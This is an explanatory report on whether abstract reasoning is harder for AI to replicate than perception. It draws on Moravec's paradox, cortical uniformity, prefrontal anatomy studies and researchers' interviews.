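| Colour photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

With random weights, either network would score about 10%. So a small genome can pass on much of a skill, although the compression here is at least a hundred times milder than the human brain would need. The skill was also rather specific, since weights compressed from digits did not help with pictures of clothing and slightly slowed the learning. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports similar compression on a non-perceptual task, judging whether a count is odd or even, so there is no sign that a bottleneck can carry only sensory skills.

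The more serious problem for the argument is that evolved learning rules may serve several abilities. Zador notes that the visual and auditory cortex have quite similar wiring, and suggests that the bottleneck favours general rules over specialised ones. A student learning algebra may therefore be using rules that evolution refined over a very long time in animals that could not do algebra. Abstract reasoning would then be a recent behaviour, but much of the machinery behind it would be old and highly optimised, so Erdil's conditions would no longer clearly distinguish it from vision.

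Zador sees the same facts as good news for engineers. He finds no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamental principle missing from a mouse's, so he thinks reason and language may be "relatively easy to achieve, provided that the neural foundation is solid". His argument therefore applies only to engineers who have already built a system with a mouse's abilities. Language models were not built on such a system, and they may have managed without one because they learned from text written by people who already had the neural foundation.

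### Which tasks researchers notice

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects the paradox itself. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* he argues that nobody ever tested it on a fair sample of tasks. A task can be easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines, which gives four combinations:

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Playing tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
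| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting stock prices |

He says researchers pay attention to tasks like soccer, which is easy for people and hard for machines, and web search, which is the reverse. Programmers solve thousands of problems that are easy for both, like tic-tac-toe, without remarking on them, and serious researchers avoid problems that are so hard for both that nobody makes progress. Anyone who looks only at the remaining tasks will see a strong inverse relationship between what is hard for people and what is hard for machines, whether or not one exists across all tasks.

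The effect can be large. Suppose that of 100 tasks, 40 are easy for both people and machines, 40 are hard for both, 10 are easy only for people, and 10 are easy only for machines. The correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for machines is then 0.6. If researchers discuss all of these last 20 tasks but only 2 from each of the larger groups, the correlation among the tasks they discuss is −0.67.

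More recent comparisons mostly go against the slogan. *HUME* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between human and model performance across 19 combinations of language and task, so models tended to do well where people did. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) also reports a positive relationship across six cognitive tasks designed for children, although the models were very good at vocabulary and very bad at mentally rotating shapes. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports little or no relationship between human ratings of a question's difficulty and its difficulty for language models.

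*Investigating Human--AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compares how long people spent on 100 puzzles with how much reasoning text AI models wrote for them. Among puzzles of the same kind, those that took people longer also tended to take the models more text. Across kinds, the relationship reversed. Arithmetic was the hardest kind for people and the easiest for every model, while mazes were the hardest for the models and easier than average for people. This is roughly what Moravec would have predicted, since he was comparing kinds of ability. It also supports Narayanan, because a different selection of puzzles could have changed the overall result.

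Tests of AI on computer tasks give Moravec some further support. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of about 50 to over 200 minutes for software, mathematics and science questions, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. METR warns that the figure for any single benchmark is noisy, and models have improved a great deal since. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a newer set of computer tasks, still shows a milder form of the pattern. Of the tasks that would take a person more than two hours, 76% were also hard for AI agents. But of those that would take under half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents and 44% were hard, which the researchers attribute to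 the demands of perception and interaction.

These are not random samples of tasks either, and they leave out tasks that require a body, where Moravec's claim is strongest. They are enough to reject the slogan as a general rule, but a claim about particular kinds of ability could still be true.

Erdil makes only the narrower claim. He thinks brains and artificial networks work on similar principles, so he expects tasks that are hard for people to be generally hard for machines too, and he uses evolution to explain the exceptions. In his account, tic-tac-toe is easy for machines because our ancestors never depended on it, while soccer is harder because it requires running and tracking, which our ancestors relied on for a long time.

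Another of Narayanan's examples is harder for the theory to explain. Judging how bright an image is takes no effort for people or machines, even though sensing light is an ancient and useful ability. Erdil's caveat can account for this, since evolution may have had no better design to find. But a forecaster can apply the caveat only if they already know that the task is simple, so the theory is much better at explaining known cases than at predicting new ones.

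### Narrow programs and common sense

Narayanan also objects to what Moravec counted as reasoning. In *Mind Children*, Moravec praised programs such as STRIPS, a 1970s-era symbolic AI planner that worked out how to stack blocks. A person had to describe the world to it as a list of facts, such as which block stood on which, and state what each action required and changed. The program then searched for a sequence of actions that reached the goal, so much of the intelligence came from the person who wrote the description. Narayanan says such programs work in closed settings with fixed rules, like chess, and break down quickly outside them. Reasoning about the real world takes common sense, which believers in the paradox usually list among the things that are hard for machines.

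Moravec had conceded much of this. In 1991 he wrote that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles. In *Ripples and Puddles* (2000) he wrote that reasoning programs were as shallow as the robot programs of the time. He thought the reasoning programs looked better only because they did things that people do awkwardly and animals don't do at all. He doubted they would acquire common sense in the coming decades.

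He expected common sense to come from robots. In his 1991 schedule, robots would first learn to get around, then to adapt and to simulate the world. They would reason like people only in the 2030s, when someone joined a reasoning program to a robot's model of its surroundings. He considered the reasoning itself the easy part, but he put human-level reasoning last because it depended on all the other abilities. This is close to Zador's condition about the neural foundation.

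The best reply on Moravec's behalf is that the paradox now rests on different examples. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) restates it for systems that pass medical licensing exams and write software, while the most capable robot in a typical home is a vacuum cleaner that regularly needs help. The newer AI systems learned from text and handle questions that nobody has translated into lists of facts, so the objection to STRIPS does not apply to them. They also picked up a good deal of common sense without a body, which Moravec doubted a reasoning program could do.

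Narayanan still does not accept that reasoning is easy for machines in open-ended fields such as law, and he doubts that it is a separate skill. He argues that a chess program can play millions of games and learn immediately who won, while nobody can mark millions of legal arguments quickly and accurately. Medical reasoning, similarly, cannot go far beyond existing medical knowledge. The difference in feedback would explain why machines improved first at mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer. Erdil's conditions group law with mathematics because both are recent skills that natural selection has barely affected, so the two accounts differ on how far law should lag behind mathematics.

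### What happened to computer vision

Vision is the hardest case for this view to explain. It is one of the oldest and most strongly selected abilities, and people once used it to illustrate Moravec's paradox. Then, around 2012, deep learning produced a sudden jump in object recognition. Narayanan adds that researchers had worked out most of the underlying ideas by the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out, but lacked the computing power that graphics processors later provided.

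Moravec had said that computing power was the obstacle. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he based his estimate on the retina, which makes detections in about a million regions of an image ten times a second. A computer needs a few hundred instructions for each of these 10 million detections, so matching the retina takes more than a billion instructions per second. Research robots had run at about a million per second for decades. He scaled the retina figure up by weight to estimate around 100 trillion instructions per second for the whole brain, an extrapolation he called risky. On these figures, machines would see well once computers became fast enough, and he thought the gap with the brain would close in two or three decades.

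This is a good defence of Moravec's forecast, but it changes what "harder" means. Vision turned out to need a great deal of computation, though the learning procedure was much easier to find than hundreds of millions of years of evolution might suggest. If the long history of an ability mainly increases the computation needed to run it, the disadvantage shrinks as computers get cheaper, and an old ability can be replicated before a new one, as object recognition was before fluent writing and general reasoning.

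Defenders can reply that labelling photographs is a small part of seeing. Animals use vision to decide where to put their feet and how to catch prey, and machines remain much worse at that. Scientific American describes humanoid robots that can repeat a dance routine on a flat floor but struggle with uneven pavements, slippery stairs and people rushing past. The reply is fair, but it could let Moravec's followers protect their view from counterexamples by dropping each part of perception from the list of hard problems as soon as machines master it.

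Narayanan warns that robotics could have its own breakthrough at any time, and that the paradox gives false comfort to people whose jobs depend on robotics remaining difficult. *NeuroAI and Beyond* gives a reason to expect slower progress in robotics. It argues that AI systems learn from fixed collections of text, images and video, which leave them poorly prepared for unfamiliar objects, surfaces and forces. This explanation is based on the available training data and does not depend on how long ago the ability evolved.

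## The view that one learning algorithm serves the whole cortex

Zador's suggestion that the genome favours general wiring rules over specialised ones is a cautious form of an older hypothesis, cortical uniformity. According to this hypothesis, all areas of the cortex run much the same learning algorithm, and they do different jobs mainly because they receive different inputs and send their outputs to different places. If this is right, reasoning should be about as hard to replicate as vision, because anyone who had replicated the visual cortex would already have most of what they needed to replicate the prefrontal cortex.

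### From Mountcastle to Hawkins

The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed the idea in the 1970s. Almost everywhere, the cortex is a thin sheet with six layers, and the types of cell in each layer and the connections between them are similar from one area to another. Mountcastle inferred that the areas also do much the same thing. On his account, the visual cortex is visual because it receives signals from the eyes.

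The best-known proponent of this view is Jeff Hawkins, who invented the Palm Pilot and now runs Numenta, a company that studies the cortex in order to build AI. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who trained as a physicist and writes about the brain, summarises Hawkins's position in *Jeff Hawkins on neuromorphic AGI within 20 years* (2019). Spread flat, the human cortex is about the size of a dinner napkin. Hawkins divides it into some 150,000 columns, each one square millimetre in area and about three millimetres deep, and says they are nearly identical. In his view, anyone who works out what one column does will understand everything from seeing a cup to Einstein's discovery of general relativity.

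Hawkins also has a proposal for the shared computation, which starts from grid cells. These neurons help animals keep track of where they are, and researchers discovered them in 2005 in a region next to the hippocampus. Byrnes explains the principle with three groups of 9, 10 and 11 neurons. One neuron in each group is active at a time, and every step to the right moves the activity on by one place. After nine steps the first group has returned to its starting neuron but the other two have not, so the combination is still new. The pattern repeats only after 9 × 10 × 11 = 990 steps, so 30 neurons can label 990 positions.

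Hawkins thinks every column of the cortex contains something similar. A column that receives touch input from a fingertip could use its map to predict what the finger will feel as it moves around a coffee cup. In the same way, a column could use a map to represent the concept of a logarithm, with mathematical operations in place of physical movements.

The extension to logarithms matters most for reasoning but is the least developed part of the theory. Byrnes found Hawkins's account of abstract thought sketchier than the rest. He also wondered where instincts fit if the cortex is uniform, and later worked out his own answer.

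Even if the whole cortex used one learning algorithm, abstract reasoning could still be harder for engineers to replicate than vision. An engineer who matches people at labelling photographs may have used a method that works only for pictures. The image networks of the 2010s, for example, had assumptions about pictures built into them, and nobody expected them to handle unrelated tasks such as extending a bus timetable. Success at vision would carry over to reasoning only if the engineer had found the cortex's algorithm or another that is equally general.

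### Ferrets, blind readers and children with half a brain

The most famous evidence for uniformity comes from an experiment on newborn ferrets by Mriganka Sur and his colleagues. They destroyed some of the usual targets of the nerve fibres from the eye and cut off the normal input to the auditory thalamus, which relays sound to the auditory cortex. Fibres from the retina then grew into the auditory thalamus, so the auditory cortex received signals from the eye as the animal developed. AI researchers often retell the experiment loosely, as though somebody had attached the optic nerve to the wrong part of the brain.

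Sharma, Angelucci and Sur reported in 2000 that neurons in the rewired auditory cortex responded to lines at particular angles, as neurons in the visual cortex do. Neighbouring neurons tended to prefer similar angles, although the map was less orderly than a normal one. In the same year von Melchner, Pallas and Sur tested what rewired ferrets could see. They rewired only one hemisphere, then trained the ferrets to go to one side for a reward when they heard a sound and to the other side when they saw a light. During training the lights appeared only where the normal hemisphere would see them. When the researchers later showed lights to the rewired hemisphere, the ferrets treated them as lights and not as sounds. Their vision through that hemisphere was less sharp than normal.

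So a piece of cortex that would have processed sound learned to process images, with some loss. But hearing and vision both involve finding patterns in a stream of signals from outside. The experiment does not test whether sensory cortex could learn to plan or to apply a rule.

Studies of blind people suggest that the visual cortex can take on work other than vision. In 1997 Cohen and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt the visual cortex of people blind from an early age as they read Braille. The readers made more errors, so their visual cortex was contributing to reading by touch. The pulses did not have this effect on sighted people feeling raised letters. Kanjlia and colleagues (2016) tested algebra. They played pairs of spoken equations to people born blind and to blindfolded sighted people, and asked whether the unknown had the same value in both equations. In the blind group,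 parts of the visual cortex became active during the task, and more active as the equations got harder. The sighted group did not show this pattern.

Such activity doesn't prove that the visual cortex helps solve the equations. The result is still the best evidence for uniformity that bears on reasoning, because it suggests that tissue that normally processes vision can take part in abstract tasks when it receives no visual input.

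Tamar Makin and John Krakauer disputed this reading of the classic experiments in their 2023 review *Against cortical reorganisation*. They argue that areas that seem to take on a new job already had some capacity for it. The visual cortex of sighted people also receives signals from other senses and from higher areas, and blindness may only strengthen what was already there. Their argument implies limits on how freely the cortex can change its function in adult patients. It does less damage to the uniformity hypothesis itself, which would lead us to expect an area to already have the capacity for several jobs.

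Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half the brain of a young child to stop severe epilepsy, and many of these children grow up to speak, read and hold jobs. Kliemann and colleagues (2019) scanned six adults who had had the operation as children. They found the usual networks in the remaining hemisphere, with stronger connections between networks than in people with whole brains. Granovetter and colleagues later found that such patients recognised words and faces fairly well, though less well than other people, whichever hemisphere remained.

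Each hemisphere has its own visual, auditory and prefrontal areas. When a child whose left hemisphere is gone learns to talk, the right temporal and frontal lobes take over from their counterparts on the left. This shows that language does not need one fixed location. People often cite these cases as proof that any piece of cortex can do anything, but the cases do not show that a visual area can become a prefrontal one.

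### One architecture for everything

In November 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, drew on the cases of the ferrets and the children to discuss how AI should be built. An interviewer had pointed out that the brain has specialised regions and asked whether the transformer could do the work of all of them. Sutskever said the apparent specialisation is deceptive. He said the cortex is extremely uniform, and that this supports the idea that builders need only "one big uniform architecture". Thompson reproduces the exchange in *AI + the human brain* (a page begun in 2021).

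In the same answer, he said he thought it obvious that the transformer could get there, but that the better question is how much effort and computation it would take compared with some other design. A single architecture could therefore be enough for every ability and still take much more effort and computation for one of them than for the others. Uniformity implies that the algorithm for reasoning is no harder to discover than the algorithm for vision, but we can infer much less from it about how much computation reasoning needs.

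Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a similar comparison in *Andrej Karpathy*, an interview published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025. He likened the transformer to a piece of cortical tissue because engineers can train it on sound, video or text and it learns the patterns in each. He compared the written-out steps of a reasoning model to the work of the prefrontal cortex, and the text in a model's context window to working memory.

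Karpathy thought AI had reproduced less of the rest of the brain. Reinforcement learning does a little of the work of the basal ganglia, structures beneath the cortex that help to select actions. He could not find a clear counterpart to the hippocampus, which stores recent experiences, and suspected that AI also lacked the process that turns a day's experience into lasting knowledge during sleep. He saw no equivalent of the amygdala or other evolutionarily old structures involved in emotion and instinct. He guessed that the cerebellum might not matter for thought.

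This inventory reverses the usual worry about the frontal lobe, since it marks the prefrontal cortex as covered and the gaps are mostly in ancient brain structures. But Karpathy offered it as a loose analogy and said he was wary of comparing AI with animals at all, because animals evolved, while language models are trained to imitate text. A reasoning model also has no part that corresponds to the prefrontal cortex. Its developers train the whole network further, and the same connections that store facts about geography also produce the reasoning.

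That fact supports the uniformity view better than the analogy does. Engineers have used one general design for images, prose and worked solutions to mathematics problems, changing mainly the data and the training signal. This shows that one algorithm can learn all three abilities, but it doesn't show whether the cortex uses one.

Karpathy himself doubted that a single algorithm could learn everything from scratch. Like Zador, he pointed to newborn animals, such as a zebra that runs after its mother within minutes of birth. He said that much of what looks like learning in young animals is the brain maturing on a schedule set by evolution.

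### Skills that evolution never selected for

By November 2025 Sutskever had left OpenAI and was running his own company, Safe Superintelligence. He still called the cortex uniform, but he had become much less satisfied with the algorithm that engineers had found. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he described models that pass very hard tests but introduce a second bug when asked to fix the first, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. He compared them to a student who becomes one of the best competitive programmers after 10,000 hours of practice, while another student does very well after only 100. Patel and Sutskever both expected the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks people in general are more like that student than models are.

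One possible reason is that evolution gave people a head start. Sutskever accepts this for vision, hearing and movement. He remembers that at five he could recognise cars well enough to drive, although five-year-olds spend most of their time at home and see little variety. Hundreds of millions of years of selection on eyesight could explain that ability.

Mathematics and programming are different, because neither existed until recently. Sutskever's inference from them runs as follows:

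- If people are reliably good at learning a skill that helped their ancestors for millions of years, an inherited head start may explain it.
- People also learn mathematics and programming reliably and from few examples, and no ancestor needed either.
- So evolution cannot have supplied a head start designed for those skills, and people probably have a better general method of learning.

The argument is about learning speed and robustness, so the fact that models now beat most people at mathematics does not refute it. A model may still be a poor learner if it needed every published competition problem, plus artificial variations on them, to reach that level.

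If Sutskever is right, the brain has the general method that the uniformity view predicts, but current AI does not. Vision, language and reasoning would still be about equally hard to replicate in full, and all three would be further from completion than test scores suggest. He uses the existence argument, treating people as proof that engineers can find the method. He guessed that building a system that learns as well as a person would take 5 to 20 years, but said it could be harder if neurons do more computation than researchers assume.

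Critics can answer that nobody learns mathematics from nothing. Reading, by comparison, is only about 5,000 years old, yet readers of very different scripts rely on much the same patch of visual cortex, close to areas that recognise objects and faces. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene calls this neuronal recycling. In his account, scripts changed until they used shapes that the visual system already handled well. Mathematics may have a similar history. Monkeys have some grasp of number, order and sameness, perhaps because these help with foraging, and people built mathematics on such abilities. They also chose notations and methods of proof that human minds could manage. Sutskever's argument could therefore only draw its examples from mathematics that humans can learn.

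On this account, how well people learn a recent skill should depend on how well it suits their older abilities. Some evidence supports this. People find it natural to reason about who is braver than whom, but they multiply long numbers slowly and make mistakes even after years of practice. This is not a clean test, because people might know exactly how to multiply but be unable to hold all the digits in mind, which would be a limit of memory rather than learning.

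The reply weakens Sutskever's argument but does not refute it. A programmer works with loops, variables and functions that call themselves, and it is hard to name a foraging problem that resembles all of these, so any abilities she reuses must be very broad. The plausible candidates are holding several things in mind, following a rule and planning a series of steps, which researchers associate with the multiple-demand network.

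Sutskever's evidence therefore fits two explanations. The whole cortex may be an excellent learner, as the uniformity view holds. Or people may have one evolved system for reasoning, partly in the prefrontal cortex, and use it to learn every new skill at school. The second explanation would make the prefrontal cortex special. Choosing between them would require testing whether the visual cortex learns new kinds of material as efficiently as a person learns algebra.

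### Learning and steering

Adam Marblestone runs Convergent Research, which organises large scientific projects, and used to work on neuroscience at Google DeepMind. In Patel's interview *Adam Marblestone*, he suggested that the brain's advantage lies in what the brain trains itself to do, and he suspects that people have looked for it in the wrong place.

Every learning system needs a score to improve. In the first stage of training, a language model's score depends only on how well it predicts the next word. Marblestone thinks evolution gave the brain a great many scores, which differ between areas and switch on at different ages. If so, an infant's brain would follow something like a curriculum, with eye contact early and language later.

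The cortex itself could be quite uniform on this account. Marblestone raised the possibility that every area learns to predict any part of its input from any other part. An area might predict a sound from a sight, or the reverse, whereas a language model always predicts what comes next. He cautioned that nobody knows whether the cortex works this way.

He takes the larger framework from Byrnes, who divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem includes the cortex and starts with very little knowledge. The steering subsystem includes the hypothalamus and brainstem and contains inborn reactions and rewards. It is hard to explain how the steering part can guide the learning part, because the steering part was fixed before birth and cannot contain information about which concepts a person will learn.

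Marblestone explained Byrnes's solution with a spider:

1. Something small and dark moves quickly towards a person. The superior colliculus, an old visual centre beneath the cortex, detects it and she flinches.
2. Part of the amygdala learns to predict the flinch from whatever was active in her brain just before it.
3. Its inputs include concepts that the cortex has learned, so the idea of a spider, and the word for it, become good predictors.
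4. When somebody tells her there is a spider on her back, the prediction alone sets off the alarm, although evolution never gave her a response to the word.

Byrnes's scheme could also explain why a guest on a podcast is embarrassed to think that a famous scientist might hear him make a mistake. Podcasts are too recent to have shaped human evolution, but evolution could supply a few crude signs of status and friendliness, and the predictors could learn the rest. Sutskever had told Patel that he knew of no good theory of how the genome specifies a desire for social standing. He had considered whether evolution makes people care about whatever a fixed place in the cortex represents, but rejected the idea because some children's brain areas all end up in one hemisphere. Byrnes's scheme doesn't require the relevant neurons to be in a fixed place, because the predictor finds them by learning.

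Marblestone's main evidence comes from atlases of cell types, which researchers make by measuring gene activity in individual cells, mostly in mice. The atlases show many more unusual, specialised cell types in the steering regions than in the cortex. He thinks inborn wiring requires this variety, because neurons can find each other without learning only if they carry matching molecular labels. The cortex needs few such labels if its circuits repeat. This also fits the genome's small capacity, since a rule about spiders takes up little space and a larger cortex needs hardly any new instructions.

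If Marblestone is right, the part that is hard to replicate is old and lies beneath the cortex, and neither the visual nor the prefrontal cortex poses a special problem. He leans towards the view that the cortex already had the potential for language before humans, and that new social instincts and a few new long-distance connections made it worth using. He does not rule out something special in the human cortex, and he calls the whole theory speculative.

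Reasoning models are hard to reconcile with Marblestone's view. They became very good at mathematics and programming through training with a very simple reward, given for correct final answers. Marblestone remarked that it was "kind of crazy" that such a basic form of reinforcement learning worked. An elaborate set of evolved rewards seems unnecessary for problems with a checkable answer. It may still matter for problems whose answers nobody can check, or for learning from as few examples as people need.

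A case that Sutskever recalled suggests a similar division. Brain damage had left a man unable to feel emotion. He was articulate and could still solve little puzzles, but he took hours to decide which socks to wear and made terrible financial decisions. The story resembles that of Elliot, a patient of the neurologist Antonio Damasio. If this is the same man, the damage was in the lower part of the prefrontal cortex, not beneath the cortex. Since he could still solve puzzles, the ability he lost was not abstract reasoning as this report uses the term. But the case also shows that the prefrontal cortex is involved in steering, so replicating only its reasoning would leave out part of what it does.

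### The dispute over size

If the prefrontal cortex ran its own algorithm, one might expect its anatomy to be unusual. People first looked at its size, which they have argued about for decades.

Textbooks long gave the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann's figures for the prefrontal cortex's share of the cortical surface. According to the review *The prefrontal cortex* (2023), he put it at 29% in humans, 17% in chimpanzees and 11.5% in rhesus monkeys. These figures suggest that the prefrontal cortex grew more than the rest of the cortex during human evolution.

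Barton and Venditti (2013), in *Human frontal lobes are not relatively large*, rejected that conclusion. They analysed five sets of measurements and found that the human frontal lobes, and particular regions within them, were about as large as expected from the size of other brain structures. They agreed that the frontal share of the brain had increased, but argued that this share tends to rise in any primate whose brain gets bigger.

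A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose that across primates, the size of the prefrontal cortex is proportional to the size of the rest of the cortex raised to the power 1.2. If a species with 100 units of other cortex has 10 units of prefrontal cortex, or 9% of the total, then a species with 1,000 units of other cortex has 158 units of prefrontal cortex, or 14%. The prefrontal share is about one and a half times as large in the second species, even though both species follow the same rule.

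In *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons*, Gabi, Neves and colleagues (2016) counted cells instead of measuring volume and found that the prefrontal region holds about 8% of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates. An earlier paper, *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many*, reported 7.6% for humans and noted 8% for the comparable frontal areas in mice. It attributes human cognitive abilities mainly to the very large total number of neurons. The human cortex has at least 16 billion neurons, so 8% is about 1.3 billion.

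Two later papers concluded instead that the human prefrontal cortex is disproportionately large. Smaers, Gómez-Robles and colleagues (2017), in *Exceptional Evolutionary Expansion of Prefrontal Cortex in Great Apes and Humans*, compared the prefrontal cortex with the motor areas of the frontal lobe and with the primary visual cortex. Across most primate species, the sizes of these areas increase together. In great apes the prefrontal cortex is larger than this trend predicts, and in humans it is larger still. The team traced the start of this expansion to the common ancestor of the great apes, some 15 to 19 million years ago. Donahue, Glasser and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative assessment of prefrontal cortex in humans relative to nonhuman primates*, compared brain scans of many humans, chimpanzees and macaques and found a larger prefrontal share in humans, especially in the white matter,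 the long fibres that connect brain areas.

| Work | What it measured | Result for humans |
|---|---|---|
| Brodmann's figures | Share of cortical surface | 2.5 times the rhesus monkey's, 1.7 times the chimpanzee's |
| Barton and Venditti | Frontal volume against other brain structures | As expected |
| Gabi and colleagues | Share of cortical neurons | About 8%, as in other primates |
| Smaers and colleagues | Prefrontal size against motor and primary visual areas | Well above the primate trend |
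| Donahue and colleagues | Share of grey matter | Up to 1.9 times the macaque's, 1.2 times the chimpanzee's |
| Donahue and colleagues | Share of white matter | 2.4 times the macaque's, 1.7 times the chimpanzee's |

Much of the disagreement comes from where researchers draw the boundary. The cell-counting studies defined prefrontal cortex as all cortex in front of the corpus callosum, the bridge of fibres between the hemispheres. This rule is easy to apply to any brain, but much of the human prefrontal cortex lies further back. Donahue and colleagues instead drew their boundaries from the structure and function of the tissue, and concluded that the older shortcut leaves out too much. The human prefrontal cortex is 10% of cortical grey matter by mass under the shortcut, and 29% of the cortical surface under Brodmann's boundary. That gap is too big to be explained by the difference between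 measuring mass and measuring surface.

How large the human prefrontal cortex appears also depends on what it is compared with. If human evolution enlarged all the association areas, which combine information from several sources, more than the primary visual cortex, the prefrontal cortex would look enormous beside the visual cortex but ordinary beside the rest of the brain. *Evolutionary Specializations of the Human Prefrontal Cortex* supports a version of this. It reports that the lobes have similar proportions in humans and great apes, but that association cortex takes up more of each lobe in humans, most of all in the prefrontal region.

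Researchers disagree about whether humans have disproportionately more prefrontal white matter than other primates. In *Prefrontal white matter volume is disproportionately larger in humans*, Schoenemann, Sheehan and Glotzer (2005) scanned 46 brains from 11 primate species and found that human prefrontal cortex differed most from that of other primates in its white matter. Barton and Venditti think such claims are mistaken, and Gabi and colleagues found about as much prefrontal white matter in humans as the number of neurons would predict.

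The prefrontal cortex probably takes up a larger share of the cortex in humans than in chimpanzees, by about a fifth when measured in grey matter. That difference is modest compared with the growth of the whole human brain, which is three to four times the size of a great ape's. It does not suggest a new learning algorithm, just as adding layers to a transformer does not make it a new kind of network.

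### Finer differences in cells and connections

A difference in size is a change of parameters, meaning more of the same parts or a different mix of them. A new algorithm would be something like a different rule for how synapses change, or a kind of circuit that other areas lack. Examining tissue under a microscope is more likely to reveal one than measuring the tissue's size.

The neuroscientist Guy Elston found that pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, have many times more dendritic spines in the prefrontal cortex than in the primary visual cortex. Spines are the small knobs on a neuron's branches where it receives most of its excitatory inputs, so a prefrontal neuron can combine many more signals than a visual one. *The uniqueness of the human brain* adds that pyramidal cells have more spines in humans than in other primates.

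This is a large difference, and the strict claim that all columns are identical needs some qualification. But the number of spines is still most naturally seen as a parameter of the same algorithm. In Hawkins's theory, a group of 10 to 40 neighbouring synapses on a dendritic branch recognises one pattern of activity. A neuron with more spines would recognise more patterns by the same method.

Semendeferi and colleagues, in *Spatial organization of neurons* (2011), compared the spacing of neurons in humans and apes at the frontal pole, the foremost part of the prefrontal cortex, and in the primary motor, touch and visual areas. The species differed at the frontal pole, where the human minicolumns (narrow vertical strings of neurons) are further apart and leave more room for connections. The human prefrontal cortex has 7.6% of the cortex's neurons in 10% of its grey matter, so it is about a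 quarter less densely packed than average. *Length of the Neurogenic Period* likewise notes that researchers have attributed frontal enlargement to connectivity and not necessarily to extra neurons.

New cell types would be stronger evidence of a new algorithm, because a new component can let a circuit do something new. *Development of prefrontal cortex* notes that the mammalian cortex gained cell types and areas as it grew, and that some researchers consider parts of the human prefrontal cortex unique to our species.

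Surveys of gene activity in single cells have found little support for the more dramatic version of that claim. Jorstad and colleagues (2023) sampled eight areas of the human cortex and found the same 24 broad classes of cell in all of them. The proportions varied from area to area, probably because the areas have different connections. The primary visual cortex stood out most, with an unusual balance of excitatory and inhibitory neurons and some specialised inhibitory cells of its own. Ma and colleagues (2022) compared the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex in humans, chimpanzees, macaques and marmosets. All but a few of the finely defined cell types occurred in all four species, though many shared types differed between species in which genes they used.

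| Finding | More likely a new algorithm or a change of parameters? |
|---|---|
| Larger share of the cortex | Parameters: more units |
| More white matter, if real | Parameters, though new long-distance routes could allow new functions |
| More spines on each neuron | Parameters: more inputs |
| Wider spacing of cells | Parameters: more room for connections |
| Different proportions of shared cell types | Mostly parameters |
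| Cell types found only in some species | Possibly a new algorithm, depending on what the cells do |

The anatomical evidence therefore supports a uniform cortex more than it supports a unique reasoning organ. The visual cortex has a more unusual mix of cells than the frontal cortex, which is odd if vision is the generic ability and reasoning the special one.

Changing parameters can still have large effects. Language models improved greatly when developers enlarged them without changing the basic design, and a network of the same design can behave quite differently after a different kind of training. Two areas with the same cells could also follow different learning rules if the cells connect differently or if chemical signals such as dopamine change their synapses in different ways. Sequencing the genes a cell uses does not show which other cells it connects to. For this reason, Marblestone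 wants neuroscientists to map the connections of an entire mouse brain, but even that map would not show how the connections change as the animal learns.

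## The view that there is no separate reasoning circuit to copy

Moravec and Chollet disagree about how hard abstract reasoning is to build, but both treat it as an ability that engineers could set out to build. Other researchers doubt that it is a distinct ability. They see reasoning as something people do with perception, memory, common sense and years of teaching, not as the job of a separate circuit. If they are right, engineers have no such circuit to copy and do not need one.

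### Narayanan's suggestion

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan accepts that reasoning is recent, but says it builds on things that animal brains have learned to do over hundreds of millions of years. He speculates that no system could learn abstract reasoning as a separate skill without them. Moravec had conceded part of this when he called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", which works only because much older knowledge supports it. But Moravec still thought somebody could add reasoning as a distinct layer once the rest was in place, while Narayanan suspects it isn't a separate layer.

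He also suggests that there may be no single general skill called reasoning. He thinks the limits on reasoning may have nothing to do with biology, because a lack of feedback in law and of knowledge in medicine holds back both people and machines. Even a perfect reasoner would need to wait for a trial before choosing between two untested drugs.

The point about shortages is a good one, but it doesn't show that there is no general reasoning skill, because shortages could hold back a general skill too. If there is no such skill, a model trained to reason only about mathematics and programming should get little better at law, and researchers can test this.

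Narayanan's first suggestion fits what happened with reasoning models. DeepSeek's model learned to reason from rewards for correct answers, but only after it had learned to predict an enormous amount of human text. However, that text also gave it a good deal of common sense. If reasoning has to rest on common sense, a machine can apparently get enough of it without the perception that people rely on.

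### Techniques that people pass on

Research on culture suggests why text might be enough. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people owe their abilities less to individual cleverness than to know-how that groups accumulated over generations. One of his examples is bitter manioc, a root that can release cyanide. Tukanoan people in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, then leave the solid part for two days before baking it. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate illness, but people who relied on it could poison themselves over many years. A cook who tried to work out which steps mattered would probably drop some important ones.

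Henrich also cites a comparison of young children with other apes. At two and a half, the children did about as well as chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and causes, but were far better at copying a solution someone had shown them.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes goes further in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018). She argues that people acquire some of their mental mechanisms through culture, as well as the knowledge those mechanisms process. She uses reading as her model. Nobody is born with a mechanism for reading, but years of teaching produce one. She makes a similar case for imitation, language and the understanding of other people's minds. Reasoning is not one of her main cases, so extending her account to it needs further evidence.

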